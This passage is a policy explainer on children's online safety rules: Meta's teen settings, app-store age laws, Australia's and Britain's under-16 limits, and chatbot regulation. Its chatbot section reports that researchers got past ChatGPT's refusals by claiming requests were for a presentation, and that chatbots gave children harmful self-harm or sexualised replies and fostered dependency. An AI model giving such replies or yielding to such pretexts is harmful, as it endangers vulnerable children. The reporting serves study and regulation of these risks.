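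Meta often cites parents' approval as evidence. In a 2025 Ipsos survey that it commissioned, 94% of American parents called Teen Accounts helpful. This shows that parents like the idea, but most have no way to know which clips a filter missed.

### How much depends on parents?

Nearly all of Meta's stronger safeguards have a parental lock. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, told Bansal and Hendrix that families should not have to rely on parents policing their children when companies could design safer products. EFF objects that the locks take control away from teenagers.

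Jain's criticism fits the feed and autoplay best, because the unprotected version is the default and a parent or child has to change it. It is weaker for the daily limit and night block, which protect a child even if her parents never open the app.

EFF's criticism is strongest for teenagers who can't safely ask a parent. To get a third hour on Instagram, a 16-year-old must link her account to a parent's. The parent can then see how long she spends on the app, whom she is connected to and who messages her, and receives alerts if she repeatedly searches for terms about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Those alerts could save a life, but the list of usernames could also reveal to a hostile father that his daughter is gay. Meta could reduce this danger by letting a parent change the time limit without seeing whom the teenager talks to.

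The night block can also isolate teenagers who need help. A distressed teenager awake at 2 a.m. can still message a friend, but she can't read or post in the Instagram community where she usually finds support. Exempting messages solves much of this problem for teenagers who have someone to write to, but it doesn't help those who don't, and group chats can still keep other teenagers awake. An exception for crisis services and recovery communities would help, if Meta could identify them reliably.

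### Who will find out whether it works?

EPIC reports that the independent audits of Meta will run for five years. The full reports will apparently stay confidential, but the auditor must publish a summary of each one, without the confidential data. Each summary will cover how Meta has carried out the measures, what the auditor recommended and whether Meta complied. PPC Land expects the first summary more than a year after the settlement.

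The summaries may not show whether teenagers are healthier. An auditor can confirm that the night block starts at midnight without learning whether anyone sleeps longer. Meta has announced a research foundation that would receive data from consenting users. This could help answer that question, but PPC Land found no mention of the foundation in the agreement.

The settlement has no randomly chosen comparison group, though AEI, an American think tank, calls it a ten-year experiment. Meta could create such a group cheaply by introducing the measures for a random half of teenagers three months before the rest. Researchers could then compare the two groups' sleep, mood and use of other apps. Without that, they can compare teenagers in the participating states with those in Florida or Canada, where the agreement doesn't apply, though other laws and habits differ there too.

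Such a comparison would be most useful for the enforced daily limit, the midnight block, the escalating pauses and the non-personalised feed. No good published study has yet tested any of these among teenagers.

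## What must mobile apps and app stores do?

A child who opens Clipwheel on a phone is dealing with several companies. Apple or Google usually controls the operating system and the app store, and advertising or analytics firms may have written parts of the app. Each can learn something about her, and lawmakers disagree about which company should have to find out her age.

### What is different about an app?

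Developers rarely write a whole app themselves. They add software development kits (SDKs), ready-made code from other companies that shows adverts, counts users or sends notifications. An SDK has the same access to the phone as the app. If a colouring app has permission to use a six-year-old's location, an advertising company's code inside it can usually read her location too, and the developer may not know.

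The phone asks before an app sends notifications or uses the location, camera or contacts, but a six-year-old may tap "Allow". In-app purchases add a financial risk, because the store often holds a parent's card details. In 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million after the FTC complained that it had not told parents that entering a password for one purchase let a child make more for the next 15 minutes.

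App stores rate apps and can remove them. Regulating the stores appeals to legislators because rules for two large stores can affect thousands of developers at once.

### What have researchers found in children's apps?

In the best-known privacy study, *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"* (2018), Irwin Reyes and colleagues ran 5,855 free Android children's apps on modified phones and recorded what data the apps sent. Software tapped the screen at random, so no parent gave consent. The researchers concluded that most of the apps were potentially breaking COPPA, mainly because of their SDKs. About 19% collected personal data through SDKs whose terms prohibited their use in children's apps.

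In 2023, Ruoxi Sun and colleagues examined 20,195 apps from Google's store. Among those designed specifically for children, 81% contained trackers and 4.5% asked for permission to use location. An app can contain tracking code that sends no data, so the 81% does not show that tracking had got worse since the 2018 study. The stores' policies and the FTC's rule have changed since both studies. Rerunning the 2018 test on current apps would show whether the changes worked.

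Adverts and sales pressure were also common. In a 2019 study of 135 apps for young children, Meyer and colleagues found advertising in 95% of them, including videos that interrupted play and adverts disguised as part of the game. In a 2022 study, Jenny Radesky and colleagues analysed 133 apps used by 160 children aged 3 to 5. Almost half the apps used lures such as virtual rewards to prolong play or encourage purchases. A smaller share used characters the children might be fond of to urge them to keep playing. Children whose parents had less education tended to use apps with more of these features.

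That study measured design, so it cannot show how much longer the children played or how much their families spent. But a four-year-old would struggle to recognize that a sad cartoon cat is meant to sell something.

### What COPPA asks of a developer

Suppose a small company makes a colouring app for six-year-olds. COPPA covers the app from the first download because it is directed to children. The company is also responsible for personal information that SDKs collect through the app. Personal information includes photographs, voice recordings, precise location and persistent identifiers, which are numbers that let a company recognise the same phone over time. Without asking a parent, the company may use an identifier to save a child's drawings, but not to build an advertising profile of her.

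For most other uses, it must first tell a parent what it would collect and get "verifiable" consent. Accepted methods include a card payment, a check of the parent's identity document and a video call.

The FTC amended the rule in 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Companies must now let parents agree to an app's own data collection without agreeing to let the company share the data with others, unless the sharing is integral to the service. The FTC does not regard sharing for advertising or for training AI as integral. Companies must also publish a written retention policy and may not keep a child's data indefinitely. They must have a written security programme, with a named person in charge and a yearly risk assessment. Before sending data to other companies, they must get written assurances that those companies will protect it.

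The FTC also proposed limits on using children's data for notifications that prompt them to return to an app, but it left these out of the final rule. COPPA therefore still does little to limit features that encourage compulsive use.

Two recent cases involved risks particular to apps. In September 2025 the US government accused Apitor, a Chinese maker of robot toys, of letting an SDK collect children's precise location without their parents' consent. Android users had to turn on location sharing before they could control the robot. The settlement included a $500,000 penalty, which the government suspended because Apitor could not pay. In January 2025 the company behind the game *Genshin Impact* agreed to pay $20 million over claims that it had collected children's data unlawfully and misled players about the odds and cost of "loot boxes", purchases with a random prize. It also agreed not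 to sell loot boxes to under-16s without a parent's consent.

### How an age signal works in California

COPPA's actual-knowledge test gives general-audience apps a reason not to ask users' ages. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, passed in 2025, largely removes that reason from January 2027 by requiring the phone to send each app an age signal, meaning the user's age band. Governor Newsom signed revisions on 10 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reproduces the final text.

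Suppose the girl lives in California and her father buys her a phone in February 2027. The set-up screen has a field for the main user's age or birth date. He enters her birth date, and nobody checks it. The operating system converts the date into one of four age bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.

When she downloads and opens Clipwheel, the company must request the signal from the operating system or the store. The signal gives her age band as 13 to 15. From then on, the law treats the company as knowing her age band, even if its engineers ignore the signal. The same applies when she uses Clipwheel's own website to create an account.

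Other laws, not the act, determine what Clipwheel must do next. California's AB 1709 bars personalised feeds and autoplay for under-16s, so Clipwheel must remove both from her account. If the signal had been "under 13", the company would also have had to comply with COPPA. The bands suit these American laws, but they would not fit the EU's proposed minimum age of 15, because 14- and 15-year-olds are in the same band.

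If the company has "clear and convincing" information of its own that the signal is wrong, it must use that information instead. For example, her father might have told Clipwheel that she is 12. The company may not ask her to change her age, request more data than it needs, or pass the signal to others for unrelated purposes.

Phones set up before 2027 must offer the age screen by July 2027. Intentional violations can cost $7,500 per affected child. A developer that makes a good-faith effort to comply is not liable if the age signal is wrong.

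The September revisions exempted open-source operating systems, whose volunteer developers had objected, and banned requests for signals that no law requires. Legislators also dropped wording that could have extended the age checks to web browsing, according to EFF.

Apple and Google have built the necessary APIs, which let one piece of software request data from another. According to KnowTheTech's *App Store Age Verification Laws*, these are Apple's Declared Age Range API and Google's Play Age Signals API, which is a test version.

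The signal has the same weakness as any self-declared age. If the girl sets up the phone herself and enters 1990 as her birth year, every app receives the same false answer. But a parent is more likely to be present when a child gets her first phone than when she opens her tenth app. A shared tablet causes a different error, because the signal describes its main user. If the main user is her father, Clipwheel may treat the girl as an adult when she borrows the tablet, and the act imposes no liability for this.

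### Laws that make the store check

Texas requires much more of app stores. Under its App Store Accountability Act, the store must verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase. It must also link the minor's account to the parent's, as the trade association CCIA's *Litigation to Protect Free Speech and Interstate Commerce* explains.

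In Texas, then, the girl cannot install Clipwheel until a parent agrees. In California she can install it, but without some of its features.

Developers must also tell the store about any "significant change" to an app so that parents can decide again whether to consent, according to *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. If Clipwheel started selling virtual gifts, the girl's parents would have to give fresh consent. If she downloaded 40 apps and made 20 purchases in a year, they would get 60 requests, not counting those for changes, and busy parents might start approving requests without reading them.

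| State | Start | What sets the law apart |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Enforceable since 28 May 2026, pending an appeal | Developers must delete age and consent data after use |
| Alabama | 1 January 2027 | The attorney general can set rules for the stores' age checks |
| California | 1 January 2027 | No age check, and no parental consent for downloads |
| Utah | 6 May 2027 | Only private lawsuits can enforce it |
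| Louisiana | 1 July 2027 | Developers can generally rely on the store's signals about age and consent |

Colorado has followed California in regulating operating systems, according to Inside Privacy's *State and Federal Developments in Minors Privacy in 2026* (2026).

Utah's enforcement rule also affects who can challenge the law. CCIA had sued the state's attorney general, but legislators then removed his power to enforce the law. That left CCIA without an official to sue, and it dropped the case on 21 April 2026, according to the law firm Loeb (2026). A developer may now have to wait until a family sues it before arguing that the law is unconstitutional.

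### Is an app store a bookshop?

The Texas law was due to start in January 2026, but Judge Robert Pitman blocked it in December 2025. He compared it to making every bookshop check customers' ages at the door and refuse entry to minors without a parent's permission, according to *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect* (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026).

In late May, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, let the state enforce the law. Its order of 4 June, *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas versus Ken Paxton* (2026), extended that permission for the length of the appeal. Two of the three judges reasoned that an app listing proposes a commercial transaction even when the app is free, because the user provides data in exchange and must accept a contract. They thought that intermediate scrutiny applied at most, and that Texas would probably pass it. The third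 judge agreed with the result but did not join the reasoning.

A 14-year-old who installs an app may agree to terms she cannot understand, so the point about contracts is a good one. But selling a book is also a commercial transaction, and a state could not require parental consent for every novel for that reason. Texas's law applies to a newspaper's app as well as to a casino game. The state's best answer is that the consent rule applies regardless of what an app contains, with narrow exceptions for emergency services and some standardised tests.

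The Supreme Court declined to intervene on 6 July, without giving reasons. At a hearing on 4 August, the appeals judges debated whether an app store is more like a bookshop or a shopping mall, according to Swift (2026), in *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law*. They appeared to be considering sending the case back to Pitman.

### Who should carry the duty?

Meta and other social media companies want app stores to establish users' ages. A parent could then prove a child's age once instead of repeating the process for Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok, and fewer companies would handle identity documents. This would also move much of the cost and some of the blame from Meta to Apple and Google.

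The stores reply that a social media company knows its own risks best, and that a weather app's developer doesn't need to know a child's age. California's 2025 act reduces the disagreement, and both Google and Meta supported it. But if the girl has 60 apps, up to 60 developers may still have to request her age band, including those whose apps pose almost no risk.

An age band reveals much less than a passport, but it could still help someone identify children's phones, and an SDK inside the app might be able to read it. California forbids developers to share the age band for unrelated purposes, but the apps tested in 2018 often broke their SDK suppliers' written rules.

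ACT (2025), a trade group for app developers that has received substantial funding from Apple, objects that these laws force small companies to collect and store more personal information. The laws do give them more data, though Texas requires developers to delete it after use and California limits them to the minimum. A small developer might also respond to an "under 13" signal by locking the child out, even from a harmless app, because that is simplest.

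The final text of the California act requires an age signal. It does not require operating systems and app stores to block young people from lawful speech, although EFF describes it that way and considers it unconstitutional. Any blocking would come from other laws or from developers acting out of caution.

Lawmakers don't entirely have to choose between regulating app stores and regulating platforms. The company that sets up the phone is well placed to hold a child's age, but only Clipwheel can change its own feed. After a Texas parent approves the app, it may still recommend diet clips to their child. Children can also easily avoid a store's check if the same service works in a web browser, so the service needs duties of its own.

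The EU's proposed KIDS Act broadly follows this division. App stores would have their own design duties, as Dreyer notes, but a store's approval would not exempt Clipwheel from the ban on accounts for under-15s. Under the existing Digital Services Act, the European Commission asked Apple and Google in October 2025 how they stop minors from downloading harmful apps, such as gambling apps and apps that create fake nude images.

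### How reliable are the stores' age ratings?

A parent deciding whether to approve an app will probably look at its age rating. Apple's ratings are 4+, 9+, 13+, 16+ and 18+, while Google's vary by region. Both companies rely heavily on questionnaires that developers fill in about their own apps.

In December 2024 two American campaign groups, the Heat Initiative and ParentsTogether Action, reported on about 800 apps in Apple's store. They judged more than 200 unsuitable for the ages Apple had given, which were 12 or younger. The result shows that unsuitable apps were easy to find, but it doesn't measure how common they are across the store, because the groups concentrated on types of app they considered risky, such as those for chatting with strangers or losing weight. Sun and colleagues found that 19% of the apps they studied had inconsistent ratings from different authorities, although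 some differences may reflect national attitudes to violence or sex.

The new state laws rely on these ratings but do not guarantee that the ratings are right. Texas requires developers to assign each app to one of four age categories, but a developer is not liable for a wrong rating if it applied widely adopted industry standards consistently and in good faith. Utah and Louisiana require an assessment of whether the app is suitable for minors, which could expose a developer to liability for a misleading rating.

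Ratings work best for apps that show everyone the same content, such as a colouring book app. Clipwheel would have one rating for all its users, whether their feeds were full of football or extreme dieting.

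## Is it better to keep younger teenagers off social media?

A minimum age for accounts keeps a child out whatever her parents think, while an age rating only advises parents about an app. A design rule, unlike a minimum age, lets a 14-year-old have a Clipwheel account but changes how Clipwheel treats it.

Legislators can combine age bans with design rules, as Britain plans to do, or let one replace the other. Under the EU's proposed KIDS Act, a service without certain risky features could still give accounts to under-15s. California's legislators replaced a proposed ban for under-16s with a rule against autoplay and personalised feeds.

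### Australia's limit of 16

Australia's age limit, the first national one of its kind, took effect on 10 December 2025. Social media companies must take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts, even if a parent gives permission. Neither children who keep their accounts nor their parents face a penalty.

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), considers that the law covers Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Other companies must assess whether the law covers their services, and only a court can settle a dispute. According to eSafety's compliance report, *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a rule of 25 March 2026 ties coverage more closely to addictive or otherwise harmful design. All ten platforms still qualify, but a company could now in principle avoid the age limit by redesigning its service.

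The maximum fine was originally A$49.5 million. In June 2026 the government proposed doubling it and letting eSafety demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). By October the maximum was A$109.2 million (about US$76 million), according to *违反未成年社交媒体禁令，澳大利亚将起诉脸书等五大平台* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relaying a Bloomberg interview with the communications minister. A November ABC News report, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026), still gave the old figure. For a company with US$10 billion in annual revenue, even the higher fine is less than 1% of that revenue.

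In October the minister expected legal action over Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. eSafety told senators in its *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* that it cannot impose fines itself and must prove systemic non-compliance in court.

The High Court heard two challenges to the law on 3 and 4 November. Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group, argue that it violates the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution. Reddit's lawyer called the law a "profound restriction on political debate", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026). The government defended it as a "modest" measure to reduce harm, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step* (2026).

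### What happened in the first three months?

Companies told eSafety that they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, and over 300,000 more by March. These figures count accounts rather than children, and one child might have had several. They also include accounts that nobody was using.

Surveys give a better picture. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15, and one parent of each, just before the limit began and again in March and April 2026. Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped design the study.

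| | Before | At three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Thought most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parent unaware of the child's social media use (among children who used it) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

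The share of children with accounts fell by a fifth, but the share using the platforms fell by only a twentieth. About 13% of the children had lost or given up all their accounts. Most of them (10% of the whole sample) still used a restricted platform without their own account. Another 5% had an account after the law began but not before.

Most children who kept accounts did not need elaborate tricks. Half said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or over, and 18% said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 11% said a parent had helped them get round the limit, and 7% had used a VPN, which disguises a user's location. According to the compliance report, some platforms also let children repeat the same check until they passed.

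eSafety's separate survey of 898 parents found a larger fall in account ownership, from 49.7% to 31.3%. That survey covered children aged 8 to 15, so the two results are not directly comparable. Some parents may also not know about their children's accounts.

Independent researchers at the University of Newcastle found a similar pattern. They followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17, and over 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Between 15% and 19% of adolescents reported using a fake account, and between 9% and 29% reported using someone else's. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose among those over 16. This rough comparison suggests that the limit may have had a little more effect than the fall alone implies, though older teenagers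 might have increased their use anyway.

Some activity moved to other apps and games. In eSafety's survey, the share of children using Pinterest, which the Australian limit did not cover, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and the share using the photo-sharing app BeReal rose from 0.2% to 2.2%. Children also played online games slightly more often, but their use of AI chatbots did not change significantly. Some of these shifts may reflect the school calendar, because the first survey ran into the summer holidays. More messaging could be an improvement if it replaces scrolling, but the children said they used social media as often as before.

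Sleep, self-esteem, distress and general well-being did not measurably change. But so few children left social media that this is almost no evidence about whether leaving helps. If quitting raised a child's well-being by half a standard deviation, a large effect, a fall in use of 4.4 percentage points would raise the average by only 0.044 × 0.5 = 0.022 standard deviations. The smallest significant change in average scores that eSafety reported was about 0.09, four times as large.

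### Britain's plan for May 2027

On 8 December 2026 the British government laid regulations before Parliament that, from 26 May 2027, raise the minimum age for social media accounts to 16. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026), they cover services that let users view other users' content and have either an infinite feed or a combination of persuasive features and prominent ways to interact with other users. Persuasive features include likes, disappearing posts and recommender systems.

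Clipwheel would be covered because its feed never ends. Replacing the personalised feed with an endless list of the newest clips would satisfy California's AB 1709 but not the British test. To keep the girl's account, Clipwheel would have to end the feed after, say, 20 clips, and either remove its persuasive features or make its comments and messages less prominent.

In May, Ofcom will publish the list of services closed to under-16s. The government expects it to include nine of the ten platforms in Australia's ban (all except Kick), plus Discord and Pinterest. The News International's *UK social media ban for under-16s to take effect in May 2027* (2026) reports a total of nearly 200 platforms and a maximum fine of 10% of global revenue. Under-16s will still be able to use messaging apps, educational and health services, services mainly for listening to music, and platforms that the government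 considers safe for children, such as Lego Play.

The government also promises three sets of feature rules, which it will lay before Parliament by May 2027:

- Under-16s could not livestream or communicate with strangers on any service, including games, unless the company persuades the government that it can manage the risk.
- Services would switch on an overnight curfew and switch off autoplay for 16- and 17-year-olds, who could reverse both settings themselves.
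- Companies could not get round the age limit by offering features such as infinite feeds to people without accounts.

The exception to the livestreaming and stranger rules puts the burden of proof on companies, as the EU's expert panel wanted.

In the government's consultation, nine in ten parents backed an age limit of 16, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026). Two-thirds of young people agreed that under-16s should not be allowed on at least some platforms. These figures may exaggerate support because people chose whether to respond.

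### France and other countries

France has chosen 15 as its age limit for social media. A 2023 law that would have required parental consent below that age never took effect, after the European Commission raised conflicts with EU law. In January 2026 the National Assembly voted for a limit that parents could not waive. EU law already governs platforms, so EU countries must notify the Commission of such rules. The Commission has not yet issued its second ruling on the French law.

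JURIST's *Australia federal court orders X to pay $465,000 fine* lists Greece, Türkiye, Malaysia and Indonesia among the countries that have followed Australia. Xinhua reports that Spain and Norway have also moved towards limits.

### The case for a limit

Supporters of an age limit make three main claims: social media seriously harms children, regulators cannot make it safe soon enough, and a limit on all younger teenagers frees each of them from the pressure to join.

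Social media has probably done serious harm to some children, but the average link with poor mental health is small. A limit for all children makes most sense if nobody can identify the vulnerable ones in advance. The risk of grooming is a stronger argument for a limit, because grooming is harmful whatever effect social media has on average well-being. But a rule against contact with strangers would address grooming without closing every account. Britain will also start its limit at about the time results are due from the Bradford trial of daily caps for 12- to 15-year-olds, so legislators will have acted without them.

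The EU's case against TikTok and Ofcom's surveys of children's exposure are good evidence that enforcement is slow. But Australia's experience suggests that age limits are slow to enforce too, since the government was still preparing its court cases ten months in. A specific ban on autoplay should be easier to enforce than a requirement to take "reasonable steps", because an inspector can open the app and see whether the next clip starts by itself.

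The argument about peer pressure is the most interesting because it explains why families might want a law instead of making their own rules. A girl who leaves Clipwheel loses a lot of company if 24 of her 25 classmates use it, but much less if only five do. The British government had something like this in mind in June, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology referred to a "new normal" in *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026).

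Early evidence from Australia offers some support. The share of children who thought those without social media were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. One child told eSafety that the law "took the pressure off having what everyone else has". Fewer parents felt pressure to conform to what other parents allowed, but just as many as before worried that their child would be left out. eSafety notes that the changes may come partly from publicity. Children's estimates of how many of their peers use social media also fell much further than actual use did. If children notice that their friends are still on social media, the pressure could return.

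### Recommendations without an account

A limit on accounts does not stop a child from watching, and it may not stop personalised recommendations either, because a recommender system can work from a record of behaviour without a name.

If the girl opens Clipwheel in a browser without logging in, the site can recognise the browser by storing a small file called a cookie, and it can record how long she stays on each clip. That is enough to start the same feedback loop as on an account. If she deletes the cookie, Clipwheel can still choose clips that resemble the one on her screen or are popular in her country.

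Losing her account protects her in some ways, because strangers cannot message her, classmates cannot mock her posts, and she has no streak to maintain. The limit therefore reduces contact and conduct risks more than content risk. But Clipwheel no longer has her date of birth, so it cannot apply protections reserved for known teenagers. Ofcom's code addresses this by treating viewers as children until an age check shows otherwise. Some platforms also restrict what guests can see, as one Australian child complained to eSafety.

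Britain's planned rule on infinite feeds without an account would close much of this gap. It would in effect be a design rule, and would apply to anyone watching without logging in, adults as well as children.

### The case against a limit

Keeping children off social media also has drawbacks for them. Before the Australian law began, 43.8% of children surveyed by eSafety expected it to affect them badly. Three months later, 19.9% said it had, while 11.5% reported a benefit and 65.4% no effect. These figures probably understate the harm an effective limit would do, because most children who had accounts kept at least one. The losses may also fall heavily on groups too small for the survey to measure, such as trans and gender-diverse children, who were too few to analyse separately. One child with a job worried about losing Snapchat, which colleagues used to swap shifts. A messaging app could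 replace that, but it is a poor substitute for a community where a gay teenager can meet new people.

A single cut-off also fits badly with the UN Committee's principle that protection should loosen as a child matures. The Australian law treats a 10-year-old and a 15-year-old alike. On average, children in the survey thought 13.6 was the right age for an account, while their parents said about 15. Those who want to exclude 15-year-olds need to show that milder rules would not protect this age group well enough, and nobody has yet shown this.

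Adults bear a cost too, because one who refuses an age check may lose her whole account, not just some of its features.

*UK under-16 social media ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that child-safety charities have warned that a blanket ban could backfire. For example, it could make platforms less safe for the children who remain. If Clipwheel officially has no 14-year-olds, it has less reason to pay for safeguards designed for them. Those who claim to be 16 get weaker protection, and those who claim to be adults may get none. In Australia, roughly one in six of all children surveyed kept an account that listed them as 16 or over, though some may have given a false age before the law began. A child who hides her account may also be slower to ask her parents for help, so the rise in parents who don't know about their children's use is worrying.

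This objection is weaker when design duties continue alongside the limit, as they will in Britain, and weaker still when a company can regain younger users by removing the risky features. A limit tied to features is easier to defend than one that excludes 14-year-olds however safe the service is, because it rewards companies for changing their design. The British government says platforms have an opportunity to build separate spaces for children. This will work only if teenagers want to use them, and there is little sign of that so far in Australia. The share of 10- to 15-year-olds there using YouTube Kids was 28.3% before the limit and 29.1% three months later, which was not a statistically significant change.

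## Do these rules fit chatbots and AI companions?

Minimum ages for social media mostly do not affect chatbots. The EU's proposed age limit for accounts would not cover chatbots, and Australian children used them about as much after Australia's limit began as before. A chatbot is software that answers a user's messages with text from a language model. An AI companion is a chatbot designed for a continuing personal relationship, often with a name and a character. Olunrewaju's *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children* separates dedicated companions from general assistants and from chatbots inside social apps, but finds that people commonly use all three for company and emotional support.

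### How a chatbot differs from a feed

Suppose Clipwheel adds a chatbot called Pip to its app. The 14-year-old girl asks Pip to explain simultaneous equations. A week later she asks it whether she could live on 600 calories a day.

Clipwheel can label every clip in its feed in advance because each one has already been uploaded, but Pip's answers don't exist until she asks a question. Clipwheel can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and have a classifier check each reply before she sees it, but both safeguards have to work on wording that nobody has reviewed.

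Pip also collects more intimate information than the feed does. The feed records that she watched a diet clip for 18 seconds, but in a chat she may type that she hates her legs and that her parents are separating. Clipwheel can store this and add it to the model's input the next time she chats.

A chatbot can also act like a friend to a child. Its replies could include flattery, requests to keep secrets or sexual content. A rule against messages from strangers would not cover these replies because no adult is involved.

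Platform laws fit chatbots and AI companions poorly. The DSA's duties for online platforms don't cover private chats with a bot, for the same reason that they don't cover messaging apps. MLex's *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* places standalone chatbots in a grey area under both the DSA and Britain's Online Safety Act. Chatbots inside a platform are easier to cover, and the EU's 2025 guidelines already mention them in their list of risks to minors. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH, 2026) wants the EU to class large standalone chatbots as very large search engines, which would bring them under the DSA's strictest duties. Britain's data code has less of a gap because it covers most apps that children are likely to use.

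### Which protections carry over?

Several rules for feeds need little change to fit chatbots. Clipwheel could keep Pip switched off until the girl looks for it, and could establish her age with the same methods it uses for her account. A night-time block on notifications would also stop one that reads "I miss you". The US Senate Commerce Committee's bill summary, *CHATBOT Act* (2026), lists rewards, nudges and notifications among the techniques that some chatbot companies use.

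Advertising rules are harder to apply to chatbots. According to a bill before the U.S. Congress, companies could put adverts in a chatbot's replies, where minors would struggle to spot them. If a chatbot promotes a protein shake during a chat about lunch, a child may mistake the advert for advice.

AI companions that simulate affection need new rules. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) imagines a companion that mentions that a child felt lonely the day before, says it missed her and promises always to be there. A filter that scores messages one at a time would pass all of these, but over months the child may come to rely on the companion in place of people.

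Pip also has to answer a suicidal girl, whereas Clipwheel can protect her by keeping certain clips out of her feed. A flat refusal could leave her alone when she most needs help, but a long sympathetic exchange that never mentions a helpline might be no better. The closest social media rule is Ofcom's requirement to direct children to support when they search for suicide or self-harm.

The same congressional bill contains a finding that safeguards weaken over long chats. This is only its sponsors' assertion, but OpenAI acknowledged the problem in its own models in August 2025. Even if the failure rate stays constant, the chance of at least one failure grows with each reply. Suppose one Pip reply in a thousand is harmful and the girl gets 30 replies a day. Over 30 days, she has about a 59% chance of receiving at least one harmful reply. If long conversations triple the rate, her chance rises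 to 93%. A tester who asks each question once, in a fresh chat, would measure only the lower rate.

### How many children use chatbots, and for what?

Ofcom surveyed 2,004 British children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September 2026. Among the children who use the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). Of those users, 53% had used one for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* adds that 35% of child users used chatbots daily, and that 64% of adults use them. It gives the 81% figure for 11- to 17-year-olds, so use among all 8- to 17-year-olds may be lower.

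If the 81% covers everyone from 8 to 17, about 43 in every 100 children online used a chatbot for schoolwork and about seven used one for company. The second number could be too low, because a girl who asks a chatbot why her friend has stopped speaking to her may not think of that as company. In an earlier Ofcom report, which used a broader question, 11% of children in the same age group had turned to AI for conversation or "as a friend", according to DIGIT.

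For *Do AI Companions Understand?*, McStay and Bakir (2026) surveyed 1,009 British companion users aged 13 to 18. Most thought the AI understood them. The survey excluded teenagers who don't use companions, who may well be more sceptical. In the United States, 12% of teenagers told Common Sense Media in 2025 that they had used a chatbot for mental health support. The *Addictive Design Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a House bill, cites this figure in its findings.

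### Harm and benefit

There is much less research on how chatbots affect children's health than on how social media does. Internet Matters (2025), a British online-safety organisation, says the long-term effects on children are unknown. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, report that some minors have encountered sexualised conversations or prompts to harm themselves, but do not say how common this is.

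The best-known case involves Adam Raine, a Californian 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, as CalMatters reports. His parents sued OpenAI, which denies responsibility. In October 2026 eight states also sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. As with the Molly Russell inquest, the evidence from Raine's chat logs concerns one child, so it can't establish how often chatbots produce such replies or how many children come to harm.

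In 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT and asked about drugs, dieting and self-harm. When the chatbot refused, they could often get an answer by saying it was for a presentation. CCDH then ran its 60 prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's interface for developers and judged just over half of the 1,200 replies harmful. Because that interface doesn't link requests to a child's account, the larger test covered the underlying model but not the protections for teenagers. The models have also changed since then.

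CCDH's 2026 slides single out Anthropic's Claude as proof that effective safeguards are technically possible. If one company's model refuses requests that another's answers, the difference is at least partly a design choice. Ofcom announced in its *Transparency notice* (2026) that it was researching chatbots and would test social media using accounts for fictional users aged 13 to 17. Testing chatbots with the same kind of account over weeks, rather than with single prompts, would be a big improvement on the tests so far.

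The benefits are easiest to measure in tutoring, where design also matters. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised trial with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems, but when they later took an exam without it, they scored 17% worse than pupils who had never had one. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers largely removed that loss.

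### The new American rules

| Law | Position on 5 December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's 2025 law, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Crisis protocol; disclosure that the user is talking to AI; break reminders for minors; no sexually explicit images for minors |
| California's September 2026 laws | Signed on 10 September | Time limits for minors; alerts to parents; yearly risk assessments; independent audits; a pause on chatbot toys |
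| New York's companion law | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Twelve banned features for under-18s |
| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | Proposed | No simulated relationships likely to create emotional dependency; limits on memory; risk assessments |

California's first law also requires companies to tell the state's health department how often they referred users to crisis services, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (2025). The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids* reports that James Steyer of Common Sense Media called the law "basically a Nothing Burger". The break reminders give his criticism some support, because they are due every three hours and a girl who chats to Pip for two hours and fifty minutes every night would never get one.

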